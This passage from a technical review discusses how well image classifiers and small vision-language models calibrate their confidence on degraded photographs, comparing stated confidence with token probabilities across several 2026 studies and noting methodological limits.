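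The results on the second dataset also support the loss as the explanation. Darknet-19 was again well calibrated and the other three models were not, although MobileNetV2 went from the highest ECE in the first test to the lowest of the three in the second. Training MobileNetV2 with cross-entropy would show how much of its underconfidence came from the loss. Routt and colleagues also added noise to the cell images, but they measured accuracy in that test, so it doesn't show whether the underconfidence would persist on noisy images.

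### Vision-language models on degraded photographs

A vision-language model answers questions about an image in words, so it has no fixed list of classes and no single softmax confidence. Researchers instead use the probability the model assigned to each token (a word or part of a word) in its answer, or a confidence score the model writes when prompted for one.

*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) compared the two on the same answers, using 100 photographs of food, each with four possible labels, and six kinds of damage at three severities. The table shows some of the results for Qwen2-VL-2B, a model with about two billion parameters. The last two columns give the ranking score (AUROC) for separating right answers from wrong ones.

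| Images | Accuracy | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99% | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Low light, severity 2 | 92% | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Low resolution, severity 3 | 92% | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Glare, severity 3 | 87% | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Low light, severity 3 | 22% | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Stated confidence averaged between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition, regardless of accuracy. Token probability was clearly the more useful signal on low-resolution images, where there were about eight errors and the 95% intervals of the two scores did not overlap. The comparison on clean images means little because it rests on a single wrong answer.

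That advantage disappeared in severe low light. Accuracy fell by 77 points, but stated confidence fell by only 2.9 points and token probability by 5.7. ECE was about 0.65 for stated confidence and 0.61 for token probability, so the model was extremely overconfident by either measure. The accuracy of SmolVLM, the other model in the test, also fell in severe low light, from 97% to 42%, and its token probabilities separated right from wrong answers no better than chance. SmolVLM stated a usable confidence in only one of five trial attempts.

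Ferdous measured confidence by averaging token probabilities over the whole answer, which is not the same as estimating the probability that the answer is right. Later tokens are often easy to predict from earlier ones, so they can raise the average. If a model gives the first token of a food's name a probability of 0.4 and the next two a probability of 1, the average is 0.8, but the probability of the whole name is 0.4. Some of the apparent overconfidence may come from this averaging.

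The type of answer can matter as much as the model. Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, used a different average, the geometric mean, to compare Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compressed to 4-bit numbers, with the much smaller SmolVLM2-500M. On short questions about photographs, Qwen's confidence was nearly constant at about 0.999, but only 55.6% of its answers were right. On captions, SmolVLM2 was underconfident, with an ECE of 0.431. Long captions contain many words that have reasonable alternatives, which lowers the average probability. The test also leniently counted a caption as correct if it shared one content word with the reference.

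Erol also blurred 100 images that both models had described or answered correctly. Each model lost 3 points of accuracy, but the blur test did not measure confidence. The two models differ in size, numerical precision and architecture, so even a difference in confidence would not have identified the cause.
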